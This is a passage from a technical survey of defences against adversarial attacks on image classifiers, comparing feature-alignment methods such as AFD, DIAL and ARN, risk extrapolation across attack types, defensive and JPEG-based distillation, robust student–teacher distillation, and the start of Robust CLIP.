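| Ordinary | 9 | 70 | 376 |
| Adversarial training | 9 | 75 | 440 |
| TRADES | 14 | 70 | 339 |
| AFD, appendix | 9 | 12 | 304 |
| AFD, main text | 6 | 9 | 76 |

On CIFAR-10, the discrepancy hardly matters, since AFD's features have far fewer dimensions by either count. On MNIST, the appendix shows no reduction compared with ordinary or adversarial training. The discrepancy is largest on CIFAR-100, where it affects the interpretation. Keeping 100 class centres equally far apart takes 99 dimensions. AFD would have more than enough with 304, and its features would be only slightly more compact than those of TRADES, but with 76 some classes would have to be closer together than others.

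AFD's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as high as adversarial training's, so its features still separated the ten classes. Losing dimensions is a problem when the extractor discards information the classifier needs, which would normally lower clean accuracy.

### Matching the wrong classes

*Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019), a survey of domain adaptation, reports the criticism that a single discriminator aligns the two domains as wholes and ignores the groups within them. The swap of cats and dogs is the extreme case. This is a practical concern with attacked images, because an attack is designed to move an image towards a wrong class. When Hou and colleagues plotted the features of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network in two dimensions, the attacked images lay in clusters belonging to the wrong classes.

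Even so, the networks whose discriminators had no class labels became fairly robust. This suggests that attacked features usually differ from clean ones in other ways too, and that removing those differences can also help the network classify attacked images correctly.

AFD, DIAL and CADA all rely on labels to guard against this failure. In *Robustified Domain Adaptation*, Zhang, Chao and Yan (2020) trained for robustness on an unlabelled target domain. Their method pulls each clean target image and its attacked copy together, and uses the labelled source images as anchors to avoid confusing the classes.

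## Making features hold across different kinds of attack

AFD and DIAL both train their discriminators on images from a single attack, PGD under the $L_\infty$ norm. An attacker can produce a different adversarial domain by changing the norm, the loss or the number of steps. When the attack is unknown, the problem is closer to domain generalisation, where a model trains on several domains and is tested on a new one, than to domain adaptation, where it can train on images from the target domain.

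### Why one attack does not cover the others

With an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, an attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 brightness steps each. The Euclidean length of that change is about 1.74, far outside an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. But the $L_2$ budget lets the attacker move a single value by 127 steps, about 16 times the $L_\infty$ limit. Neither set of allowed images contains the other, so training on one does not cover all of the other.

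Attacks can differ even when they share a norm. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret et al., 2022) trained a ResNet-18 on $L_2$ PGD and tested it during training with two $L_2$ attacks, PGD and C&W. Accuracy under one could rise while accuracy under the other fell, probably because the two attacks optimise different losses.

They also tested whether a classifier can tell which attack produced an image. They attacked CIFAR-10 airplane images in nine ways and subtracted the originals to leave only the perturbations. A vision transformer with only its last layer retrained identified the correct attack 45.1% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The hardest pair to separate was PGD and a strong version of DeepFool, an attack that moves an image towards the nearest decision boundary. Both used the same norm and budget, and a classifier trained on just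 these two reached 63%. These results suggest that the domains differ but overlap. The experiment used perturbations rather than features, so it doesn't show how far apart the attacks are inside a trained defence.

### AFD and DIAL on attacks absent from training

The table gives more of Bashivan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 measurements of the area under the accuracy curve, for the Wasserstein version of AFD and three other networks.

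| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | TRADES | AFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $L_\infty$ | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| PGD, $L_2$ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| PGD, $L_1$ | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| DeepFool | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| C&W | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| AutoAttack | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

AFD has a large lead in every row except the last, where TRADES is slightly ahead. The AutoAttack scores overstate the robustness of all four networks. The ordinary network classified no image correctly at 8/255, the smallest AutoAttack budget tested, yet it scored 0.12. That score is the area under a straight line from its clean accuracy at budget zero to 0% at 8/255. Without the area between budgets of zero and 8/255, AFD would score about 0.13 and TRADES about 0.15.

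Bashivan and colleagues ran AutoAttack only under $L_\infty$, the norm used in training, and it removed AFD's lead there. On CIFAR-100, AFD beat TRADES under $L_\infty$ PGD, 0.18 to 0.16, but trailed it under AutoAttack, 0.13 to 0.15. The $L_1$ and $L_2$ results come from PGD alone, so they are weak evidence that AFD's invariance extends to other norms.

Levi and colleagues tested DIAL on CIFAR-10 with six attacks that it had not trained on.

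| Attack | Adversarial training | DIAL, KL form | DIAL, CE form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.10% | 85.25% | 89.59% |
| PGD, $L_2$, budget 0.25 | 81.41% | 80.98% | 85.38% |
| PGD, $L_2$, budget 0.5 | 76.82% | 76.05% | 80.51% |
| PGD, $L_1$, budget 7.84 | 79.86% | 78.69% | 83.62% |
| PGD, $L_1$, budget 12 | 76.17% | 74.84% | 80.00% |
| DeepFool, $L_2$ | 84.15% | 84.53% | 88.88% |
| DeepFool, $L_\infty$ | 67.29% | 68.43% | 69.50% |

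The CE form has the highest accuracy in every row, but its higher clean accuracy can account for nearly all of its lead. Under the $L_2$ attack with a budget of 0.5, it leads adversarial training by 3.69 points, down from 4.49 on clean images. The CE form lost 9.08 points under this attack and adversarial training lost 8.28, so they kept 89.9% and 90.3% of their clean accuracy, respectively. The CE form lost more points than adversarial training in five of the six tests. The exception is $L_2$ DeepFool, under which both networks lost less than one point.

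The KL form is easier to compare with adversarial training because their clean accuracies are almost the same. It did better than adversarial training under both DeepFool attacks but 0.4 to 1.3 points worse under all four $L_1$ and $L_2$ PGD attacks. The CE form is still the better choice for a user who wants the most correct answers under these attacks, but the results give little reason to think that invariance to $L_\infty$ PGD protects against other norms.

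The same is true of corruptions, such as fog, blur and noise, which nobody has optimised to fool the network. On CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test set, DIAL did better than adversarial training on all 18 types of corruption. Averaging the individual scores gives 81.2% for DIAL and 76.8% for adversarial training. Levi and colleagues don't name the DIAL variant, but it is almost certainly the CE form, because it scored 87.14% on images with altered brightness, which is higher than the other variants' clean accuracy. If so, DIAL kept 90.6% of its clean accuracy and adversarial training kept 90.2%, so DIAL's lead again comes almost entirely from its higher clean accuracy. Bashivan and colleagues did not test AFD on corruptions.

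### Removing the traces of each attack

In *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* (2021), Zhou and colleagues trained a pre-processor, the adversarial noise removing network (ARN), on more than one attack. ARN turns an attacked image into features, rebuilds a clean-looking image from them, and passes that image to an ordinary classifier.

In ARN, an attack discriminator predicts which of the $K$ training attacks produced an image, using features from an encoder. AFD trains its extractor to make attacked features look clean, but with several attacks there is no single opposite label to use as the target. ARN instead trains its encoder to make the discriminator give every attack the same probability. With two attacks, for example, this training pushes probabilities of 90% and 10% towards 50% each.

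This removes only the differences between the training attacks. If both are versions of PGD, their features can match while the encoder remains helpless against an attack that bends the image. Zhou and colleagues call this a bias in the training attacks, and try to correct it with a second term:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}\left(P_k \,\|\, \mathcal{N}\right).$$

Here $P_k$ is the distribution of features from attack $k$, and $\mathcal{N}$ is a fixed multivariate normal distribution. This term is adapted from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each $P_k$ with the average of them all, by replacing that average with $\mathcal{N}$. Unlike the average, $\mathcal{N}$ does not depend on which attacks the researcher chose. But training can apply the term only to attacks it includes, so it does not guarantee that features from a new attack will also follow $\mathcal{N}$.

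A decoder then rebuilds the image. Its main loss is the squared difference between the rebuilt pixels and those of the clean original. This loss also trains the encoder, which could otherwise discard everything about the image. Squared error tends to blur textures, so another discriminator learns to tell rebuilt images from real ones, and the decoder learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. No part of the loss uses class labels.

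The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, converted from the paper's error rates. ARN and HGD, an earlier denoising pre-processor, were trained on targeted and untargeted PGD attacks.

| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | ARN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.14% | 89.59% | 91.79% |
| Untargeted PGD | 48.98% | 60.56% | 61.34% |
| AutoAttack | 46.34% | 57.66% | 61.06% |
| Spatial transformation | 55.14% | 57.11% | 63.19% |
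| Wasserstein attack | 59.68% | 62.33% | 75.83% |

The last two attacks differ most from PGD. A spatial transformation shifts pixels slightly, and the Wasserstein attack moves brightness between nearby pixels. ARN's lead over HGD is less than one point under PGD but 6.1 and 13.5 points under these two, which supports the claim that ARN's features generalise better. When Zhou and colleagues removed the normal-distribution term, robustness to spatial transformations fell significantly.

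ARN also did well against printed-style patches on traffic signs. After training on two kinds of patch, it had error rates of 6.90% and 6.03% on two new kinds, compared with 61.21% and 56.03% without a defence. The pre-processor can also protect classifiers it was not trained with. When Zhou and colleagues placed an ARN trained for a ResNet in front of two other architectures, accuracy was higher under untargeted PGD and lower under targeted PGD, by about three to five points each.

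The choice of training attacks still matters. On MNIST, replacing targeted PGD with a spatial attack in training cut the error under the Wasserstein attack from 25.79% to 16.32%, but raised the error under untargeted PGD from 1.85% to 3.66%. Zhou and colleagues advise choosing training attacks that roughly cover the ones expected later and retraining when new attacks appear, so the method offers much less than robustness to any unseen attack.

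### When the attacker knows about the pre-processor

In the tests above, the attacker computed gradients through the classifier but not through ARN. This makes the comparison with adversarial training unequal, because an adversarially trained network has no separate component to hide from the attacker. Zhou and colleagues also tested attackers who knew more about the defence.

In one test, the attacker has a full copy of ARN and runs targeted PGD on the pre-processor and classifier together. On MNIST, the easiest dataset in the paper, ARN's accuracy was 41.48% in the milder of two settings and 0.05% in the harder one, compared with 37.50% and 0% for HGD. Zhou and colleagues say that ARN reduces error under this attack by 24% on average compared with other pre-processors, but that figure matches only the milder setting. They report no such test for CIFAR-10.

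Another attacker uses backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique for attacking pre-processors whose gradients are unavailable or useless. It runs the image through the pre-processor as normal, but computes the gradient as if the pre-processor had left the image unchanged. Against BPDA with 40 steps, ARN kept 75.35% accuracy on MNIST and 39.53% on CIFAR-10, while APE-GAN, another pre-processor that rebuilds images, kept 27.99% and 10.94%. However, BPDA is the weaker test, because ARN is a neural network and an attacker with a copy can compute its gradients directly.

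A third attacker builds a different pre-processor, attacks it, and tries the resulting images on ARN. On MNIST, accuracy with ARN was at least 89% on PGD images made this way. Like other transfer attacks, this test gives little evidence of how ARN would perform against a white-box attacker.

ARN fails against white-box attacks because it trains on images from attacks on a fixed classifier. Unlike AFD, it does not regenerate these images as the encoder changes. An attack on the encoder and classifier together therefore produces images from a domain not included in training. As future work, Zhou and colleagues suggest attacking the whole system during training.

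### Penalising differences in loss between attacks

Ibrahim and colleagues, who include three of AFD's authors, put the penalty on the loss instead of the features. Their method, risk extrapolation (REx), comes from domain generalisation. If $\ell_i$ is the average classification loss in domain $i$ and there are $n$ training domains, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n).$$

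The variance is zero when the network has the same loss in every domain. The hope is that a network with similar losses under several attacks will also have a similar loss under a more extreme one. REx doesn't require the features to match, so it doesn't penalise the harmless differences that AFD removes.

The gradient shows how strongly REx favours the hardest attacks. Writing $\bar\ell$ for the mean loss, the weight on the gradient from domain $i$ is

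$$\frac{1}{n}\left[1 + 2\beta(\ell_i - \bar\ell)\right].$$

Suppose the loss is 0.4 on clean images and 0.6, 0.8 and 1.4 under three attacks, and $\beta = 10$, as in most of the experiments. The mean loss is 0.8, and the weights on the four domains are −1.75, −0.75, 0.25 and 3.25. The first two are negative, so a training step tends to raise the loss on clean images and the weakest attack to bring them closer to the others. REx is therefore likely to reduce clean accuracy somewhat.

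It was not obvious that REx would help, because domain generalisation methods often do no better than ordinary training on all the domains pooled together, and they usually assume that the domains stay fixed. Ibrahim and colleagues added REx to two existing defences partway through training. The first, "Avg", minimises the average loss over several attacks. The second, multi steepest descent (MSD), trains on a single combined attack that takes whichever $L_1$, $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ step raises the loss most.

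The Avg network was a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and on adversarial examples from $L_\infty$ PGD, DeepFool and C&W. The "Held-out attacks" in the table are stronger versions of PGD and DeepFool, plus AutoAttack under $L_\infty$ and $L_2$. No network trained on any of these. In this row and the next, an image counts as correct only if every attack fails.

| Test | PGD training | Avg | Avg + REx | MSD | MSD + REx |
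|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 80.8% | 80.0% | 76.8% | 78.6% | 77.4% |
| Held-out attacks | 28.9% | 16.9% | 27.9% | 27.4% | 30.3% |
| All attacks | 16.9% | 14.2% | 23.5% | 16.5% | 19.6% |
| C&W | 17.4% | 14.5% | 29.6% | 17.9% | 20.9% |
| Recolouring | 50.5% | 24.5% | 63.5% | 56.0% | 58.2% |
| Spatial transformation | 12.1% | 4.0% | 31.8% | 17.6% | 22.7% |
| Corruptions | 52.3% | 26.5% | 48.2% | 42.1% | 51.2% |

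REx improved both defences on every test except clean images. The main result is a rise in accuracy under all attacks from 16.9% with PGD training to 23.5% with Avg and REx. However, Avg with REx trained on C&W and PGD training did not, and C&W hurts the PGD-trained network more than any other attack in that test. On the held-out attacks, PGD training was one point ahead of Avg with REx, and only MSD with REx beat PGD training, by 1.4 points. Training on C&W was not enough by itself, since Avg without REx also trained on it and kept only 14.5% accuracy.

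Results on the recolouring and spatial attacks are better evidence of generalisation, because none of the networks trained on similar attacks. Avg with REx beat PGD training by 13 points on one and almost 20 on the other.

On MNIST, with a small three-layer network, REx raised Avg's accuracy from 3.4% to 25.9% under all the attacks together, except for one PGD attack with a budget of 0.4 that defeated almost every network. Clean accuracy fell from 99.0% to 90.0%, a large drop for a dataset where even simple networks make few mistakes.

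Ordinary PGD training still scored highest on corruptions, at 52.3%. These scores can't be compared with DIAL's because the test conditions evidently differed. Levi and colleagues' adversarially trained network averaged 76.8% on the same benchmark.

Training on several attacks also takes a lot of computation. REx itself adds little, but training on PGD, DeepFool and C&W took about eight times as much computation as training on three PGD attacks or MSD.

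### Work from 2026

Later papers test robustness to several norms more strictly. *S2O* (2026) reports union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under all three of the $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ versions of AutoAttack. Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest of the three separate scores, so a strong result under one norm can't make up for a weak one under another. The method regularises training with second-order statistics of the network's weights. The paper claims that adding this regularisation to an existing multi-norm defence gives the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two sets of budgets, one with $L_\infty$ at 2/255 and the other at 8/255.

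Other researchers still rebuild the image before classifying it, as ARN does. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests such pre-processors on $L_1$ attacks with a budget of 12 and $L_2$ attacks with a budget of 1, which the defences had not been prepared for. Its better variant kept 70.18% accuracy on SVHN under the $L_2$ attack. On CIFAR-100 under the $L_1$ attack, its other variant kept only 12.97%, slightly less than the 13.51% kept by DiffPure, a 2022 defence that rebuilds images with a diffusion model.

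*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (September 2026) describes progress against diverse attacks as limited. It finds that new training objectives such as TRADES improve only slightly on adversarial training, while larger models and ensembles need too much computation to be practical.

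## Copying robust features from another network

AFD, DIAL and ARN learn to remove the effect of an attack by comparing clean images with attacked ones. A student network can also learn to do this by training to reproduce the outputs or internal features of another network, the teacher.

Two older defences have confusingly similar names. Defensive distillation, from 2015, uses a teacher, but the teacher is an ordinary, non-robust network. Feature Distillation, released in 2018 and presented at a conference in 2019, is a form of JPEG compression and has no teacher. Both looked very strong in their first tests and much weaker in later ones.

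### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to shrink networks. A large teacher network labels the training images with its class probabilities, and a smaller student network trains on these soft labels. A soft label carries more information than an ordinary one. If the teacher gives a handwritten digit a 60% probability of being a 7 and 40% of being a 1, the student learns that this 7 looks rather like a 1.

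Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept the student the same size as the teacher. They hoped that soft labels would stop it from becoming overconfident, and so make its outputs less sensitive to small changes in the image. Both networks compute their probabilities from the logits $Z_i$ with a temperature $T$:

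$$p_i = \frac{e^{Z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j/T}} .$$

A high temperature moves the probabilities closer together. The teacher trains at a high temperature $T$, often 100, and labels the training set at the same temperature. The student trains on those labels, also at $T$, but uses $T = 1$ at test time.

Papernot and colleagues tested the student with an attack that changes a small number of pixels. The attack's success rate fell from 95% to 0.5% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM.

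In their original analysis, Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that a perfectly trained student would be no more robust than its teacher, because the student's loss is lowest when it reproduces the teacher's probabilities exactly. But they argued that real training never reaches that point. They also showed that a higher temperature shrinks the gradients an attacker uses, as long as the logits stay fixed.

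But training divides the logits by $T$, so the student learns to make them about $T$ times larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$.

This is enough to explain the results. Suppose an ordinary network gives a cat image logits of 5 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The probability of "dog" is 0.7%, and an attacker can compute how each pixel affects it. In a distilled network the logits might be 500 and 0. At $T = 1$, the probability of "dog" is then about $10^{-217}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, along with the gradient. Multiplying all the logits by 100 never changes which one is largest, so the predictions stay the same and only the gradient is lost. This is an early case of gradient masking.

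Dividing the logits by $T$ before computing the gradient fixes this. With this change and two smaller ones, the pixel attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images against the distilled network, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner point out that they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it provides no evidence that distillation helped.

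In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner also tested whether a higher temperature makes the network harder to fool. In the original experiments, the attack's success rate on MNIST had dropped from 91% at $T = 1$ to 24% at $T = 5$ and 0.5% at $T = 100$, which looked like strong evidence that distillation worked. With their own $L_2$ attack, they found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the size of the change needed to fool the network.

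On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average $L_\infty$ change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class from 0.013 to 0.023. That is a large relative increase, but 0.023 is still within the usual budget of 0.031. Dividing the logits by $T$ did not make FGSM work again, and Carlini and Wagner said they did not know why.

### The JPEG defence

In *Feature Distillation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) tried to remove the attack from the image before the network classifies it. They did this by changing which information JPEG compression throws away.

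JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rewrites each block as 64 coefficients, one for each frequency. Low frequencies describe gradual changes in brightness across the block, and high frequencies describe fine detail. JPEG then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Decompression multiplies that number by the step size. With a step size of 30, a coefficient of 44 becomes 1 and decompresses to 30.

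Standard JPEG uses larger quantization steps for high frequencies because people are less likely to notice errors there. But FGSM's changes were spread almost evenly over all 64 frequencies, so standard JPEG leaves much of the attack in place. When Liu and colleagues compressed ImageNet pictures at quality 50, FGSM still succeeded 62% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by about eight points.

They first worked out how large the rounding steps must be. If an attacker changes each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ brightness levels, no coefficient can move by more than $8\epsilon$. Rounding removes any shift smaller than half a step, provided the coefficient started at a multiple of the step. The step must therefore be larger than $16\epsilon$.

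Rounding can make the attack worse when a coefficient doesn't start at a multiple of the step, which is usually the case in a new image. With a step of 30, a clean coefficient of 44 rounds to 30. If the attack raises it to 49, it rounds to 60, so rounding turns a shift of 5 into a shift of 30.

To avoid this, Liu and colleagues proposed a two-pass version in which the camera also compresses the picture with the new steps. The first pass changes the coefficient from 44 to 30 before the attacker receives the image. If the attacker adds 5, making it 35, the second pass returns it to 30. The two-pass defence works only if the attacker changes the image after the camera has compressed it. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign or supplies the image file bypasses the first pass.

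The last stage recovers some clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues measured how much the coefficient at each frequency varies across clean images, assuming that the network relies most on the frequencies that vary most. They gave the 15 most variable frequencies a quantization step of 20 and the other 49 a step of 30.

By their own formula, a step of 30 removes changes of up to about 1.9 brightness levels, and a step of 20 only about 1.25. Removing changes of 8 levels, the standard attack limit on CIFAR-10, would require steps larger than 128, which would also destroy much of the picture.

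The table shows results on ImageNet with a MobileNet, a small network designed for phones. The attacker knew the network but not the defence. Image quilting rebuilds a picture from patches of other pictures, and total variance minimisation drops random pixels and smooths the rest.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 3.5% |
| Standard JPEG, quality 90 | 69.0% | 21.3% |
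| Image quilting | 63.5% | 50.5% |
| Total variance minimisation | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Feature Distillation, one pass | 68.5% | 56% |
| Feature Distillation, two passes | 68.5% | 91% |

The averages come from 100 images per attack, all of which the undefended network had classified correctly. Accuracy varied widely between attacks. The one-pass version was 86% accurate under the $L_2$ C&W attack but only 13% accurate under the much simpler FGSM.

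Liu and colleagues then used BPDA, with full knowledge of the defence, to attack the one-pass version on a larger network, which had 78% clean accuracy before any defence. Accuracy under attack was 10% with the original steps, 42% with doubled steps and 60% with tripled steps. In the abstract, they put the loss of clean accuracy for the 60% result at about one point, but their results show a drop from 78% to 74%. They did not report a BPDA test of the two-pass version, which had the best scores in the table.

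### An attacker who queries the JPEG defence

In Liu and colleagues' own black-box test, the attacker built a substitute network without sending any images to the defence. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) gave the attacker that access. The attacker starts with some of the defender's training images, discards their labels, and has the defended network relabel them. It trains a substitute on these labels, creates more images from the ones it has, labels them the same way, and repeats. It then uses the substitute for a transfer attack on the defence. Because the substitute learned from the defence's labels, it copies the effect of the compression along with the classifier.

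Mahmood and colleagues measured each defence by how many more attacked images it classified correctly than an undefended network under the same kind of attack. They varied the attacker's share of the training data from 1% to 100%. On Fashion-MNIST, the JPEG defence did worse than no defence at every level. On CIFAR-10, it did worse or about the same at every level except 100%, where it was 13.8 percentage points better than no defence.

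Oddly, the only gain came against the attacker with the most data. But the score is a difference between two networks, so it can rise because the undefended network got worse. Either way, the gain is small. Mahmood and colleagues counted anything under 25 points as marginal, and seven of the nine defences they tested scored below that on each dataset.

The re-test used much smaller images than Liu and colleagues had designed the defence for. A CIFAR-10 image has only 16 JPEG blocks, and Mahmood and colleagues had to choose new settings for it, so the result doesn't prove that the defence would fail in the same way on ImageNet. But a defence that barely helps against an attacker who sees only labels is unlikely to help against a stronger attacker who has the weights.

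### Learning from a robust teacher's outputs

Large networks gain more from adversarial training than small ones, but a phone or camera may only have room for a small one. This problem led to the idea of copying robustness from a network that already has it, which neither defence does.

Ordinary distillation mixes the true label with the teacher's opinion. With $S$ for the student and $T$ for the teacher, the loss given in *Model Mimic Attack* (2024) is

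$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(S(x), y) + (1-\alpha)\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\left(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature for the second term and $\alpha$ sets how much the label counts. The factor $\tau^2$ makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperatures.

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, found that a student can inherit a large amount of robustness from a robust teacher even if it trains only on clean images. Their own method, ARD, adds attacked images for the student:

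$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(S(x), y) + (1-\alpha)\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\left(T(x)\,\|\,S(x')\right).$$

Each training step generates a new $x'$ by attacking the student, while the teacher receives only the clean image. ARD is close to TRADES, but it takes its target from a network that is already trained. In TRADES, both outputs come from the network being trained, so the target changes during training and is poor at first.

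Goldblum and colleagues report that their students were decisively more robust than adversarially trained networks of the same architecture, but they tested them a year before AutoAttack was released.

A student can also inherit the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher gives a clean image of a cat 30% for "cat" and 60% for "dog". In ordinary distillation with $\tau = 1$, the loss is lowest when the student's output is a weighted average of the label and the teacher's output. If $\alpha = 0.5$, this average gives "cat" 65%, so "cat" is still the top class. If $\alpha = 0.1$, it gives "cat" 37% and "dog" 54%, so the student learns the error.

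ARD is more exposed to this problem. Its label term covers only the clean image, so the student's output on the attacked image has one target, the teacher's wrong answer. The label can correct that output only through the weights the student uses for both images.

In introspective adversarial distillation, the student adjusts how much it relies on the teacher. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*. They noticed that the teacher is trained to resist attacks on itself, but the adversarial examples used in distillation are made by attacking the student. As the student improves, these examples change, and the teacher may classify fewer of them correctly.

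Their method therefore shows the teacher both images. It uses the attacked one to set a weight, $w = T_y(x')^{\beta}$, where $T_y(x')$ is the probability that the teacher gives the correct class and $\beta$ controls how quickly trust falls. Leaving out temperatures, the main part of the loss is

$$w\,\mathrm{KL}\left(S(x')\,\|\,T(x)\right) + \gamma\,(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}\left(S(x')\,\|\,S(x)\right),$$

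with $\gamma$ as the weight on the second term. If $\beta = 1$ and the teacher gives the attacked cat a 90% probability of being a cat, the student mostly copies the teacher. If the teacher gives it 10%, the student mostly relies on its own answer for the clean image, much as in TRADES. The student's own answer can be wrong as well, particularly early in training.

A more robust teacher often doesn't produce a more robust student. Researchers had attributed this to saturation, meaning that a small student stops benefiting once its teacher passes a certain size or level of robustness. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) offers another explanation. It measures how many of the adversarial examples that fool the student also fool the teacher, and identifies this transfer as a key factor in whether distillation works. The teacher's confidence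 on the student's attacked images affects how much the student overfits.

This is hard to reconcile with introspective distillation, which relies least on the teacher for images that fool both networks. One possible reason is that a very strong teacher gives confident answers to images that are much too hard for the student, and the student can only memorise them. If so, a teacher's robust accuracy is a poor guide to how well it teaches, and the choice of teacher should also depend on the student.

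### Matching features inside the network

When the teacher and student have different classes, the student can't use the teacher's class probabilities, but it can still copy features from earlier layers. Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, copied features this way to adapt a network to a new kind of image without target labels. Ordinary adversarial training needs those labels to compute its attacks, so they instead used existing robust networks trained on ImageNet as teachers.

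They first tried a simpler method. Domain adaptation usually starts from a network trained on ImageNet, called the backbone. They replaced the ordinary backbone with an adversarially trained one and changed nothing else. Much of the robustness survived, although earlier work suggested it would disappear once training began to change the backbone's weights. Clean accuracy fell, by almost 20 points in the worst cases.

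The full method, robust feature adaptation (RFA), starts from a backbone with only weak adversarial training, which keeps more clean accuracy. During adaptation, it also matches the features of four more robust teachers, picking one at random at each step. The matching covers several intermediate layers. Both networks receive the same clean images from the source and target domains, and RFA never generates an attack while adapting.

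The loss compares relationships between images, so the features themselves don't have to be equal. For a batch of $b$ images, let $Q$ be a matrix with one row of features per image. Then $QQ^\top$ contains the similarity between every pair of images. After scaling each row to length 1 to get $G$, the loss for one layer is

$$\frac{1}{b^2}\,\| G_{\text{teacher}} - G_{\text{student}} \|_F^2 ,$$

the sum of squared differences between the two matrices, divided by $b^2$. Suppose the teacher gives two images the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the student gives them (0, 1) and (1, 0). A direct distance between the features would be large, although the student has only stored the same information in a different order. Here both matrices are the same and the loss is zero.

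This matters because the student already has its own features. On the synthetic-to-real dataset VisDA-2017, with the adaptation method CDAN, the similarity loss gave 43.49% robust accuracy, compared with 13.53% for a direct $L_1$ distance and 1.76% for a direct $L_2$ distance. Clean accuracy was also at least 13 points lower with either distance than with the similarity loss.

The main result is the rise from 0% to 43.49% on VisDA-2017. The table compares it with the simpler approach of changing the backbone. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy. DANN is the domain-adversarial training of Ganin and colleagues, and the other names are other adaptation methods.

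| Adaptation method | Ordinary backbone | Robust backbone | RFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.05% / 0% | 25.67% / 6.64% | 44.65% / 11.10% |
| DANN | 71.34% / 0% | 65.79% / 38.21% | 65.32% / 34.11% |
| DAN | 61.79% / 0% | 42.24% / 22.11% | 55.70% / 21.59% |
| JAN | 63.70% / 0% | 55.08% / 32.15% | 62.95% / 32.81% |
| CDAN | 74.23% / 0% | 68.00% / 41.67% | 72.03% / 43.49% |
| MDD | 72.20% / 4.03% | 67.72% / 39.50% | 72.90% / 47.66% |

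With CDAN, changing the backbone accounts for 41.67 of the 43.49 points. RFA adds less than two points of robust accuracy and four of clean accuracy. With DANN, RFA does worse than the robust backbone on both measures. RFA helps most clearly with MDD, adding eight points under attack and five on clean images.

When Awais and colleagues applied RFA with MDD to a student with ordinary pre-training, it reached 7.63% robust accuracy, compared with 4.03% without RFA. A student that started out weakly robust reached 40.61%. Matching features on clean images therefore gave the ordinary student almost no robustness. This is probably because the student can reproduce the teacher's similarities on clean images using patterns that an attack can change, and the loss does not penalise it for doing so.

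Goldblum and colleagues found that distillation on clean images transferred much more robustness than Awais and colleagues did. The two results don't contradict each other, because Goldblum and colleagues matched outputs within a single task, while Awais and colleagues fine-tuned a student that was already trained. Together, the results suggest that clean-image distillation is unreliable unless the student is trained on adversarial examples or starts out partly robust.

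These tests used 20-step $L_\infty$ PGD with a budget that the paper gives as 3, presumably 3/255, which is well under half of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Awais and colleagues found that more steps made little difference. In one comparison, going from 20 to 100 steps lowered RFA's accuracy from 40.87% to 40.11%, and lowered that of a robust backbone with similar clean accuracy from 28.21% to 24.69%. They didn't run AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack, so the figures are best read as upper limits on robust accuracy.

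Robust teachers are also useful without an attack. Clean accuracy on VisDA-2017 with MDD rose from 72.20% to 79.42% when very weakly robust networks were used as both backbone and teachers. The features these teachers pass on seem to depend less on the details that separate synthetic images from real ones.

### Keeping CLIP's embeddings under attack

Unlike these student–teacher methods, which all use a robust teacher, *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) uses one that is not robust. CLIP is an OpenAI model that turns images and captions into vectors, called embeddings, and places a picture close to text that describes it. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, use CLIP's image encoder to process those pictures, so an attack on the encoder can change what they write.

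The student starts as a copy of CLIP's image encoder. Let $\phi_0$ be the original encoder, which stays fixed, and $\phi$ the copy. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi(x') - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2\right].$$

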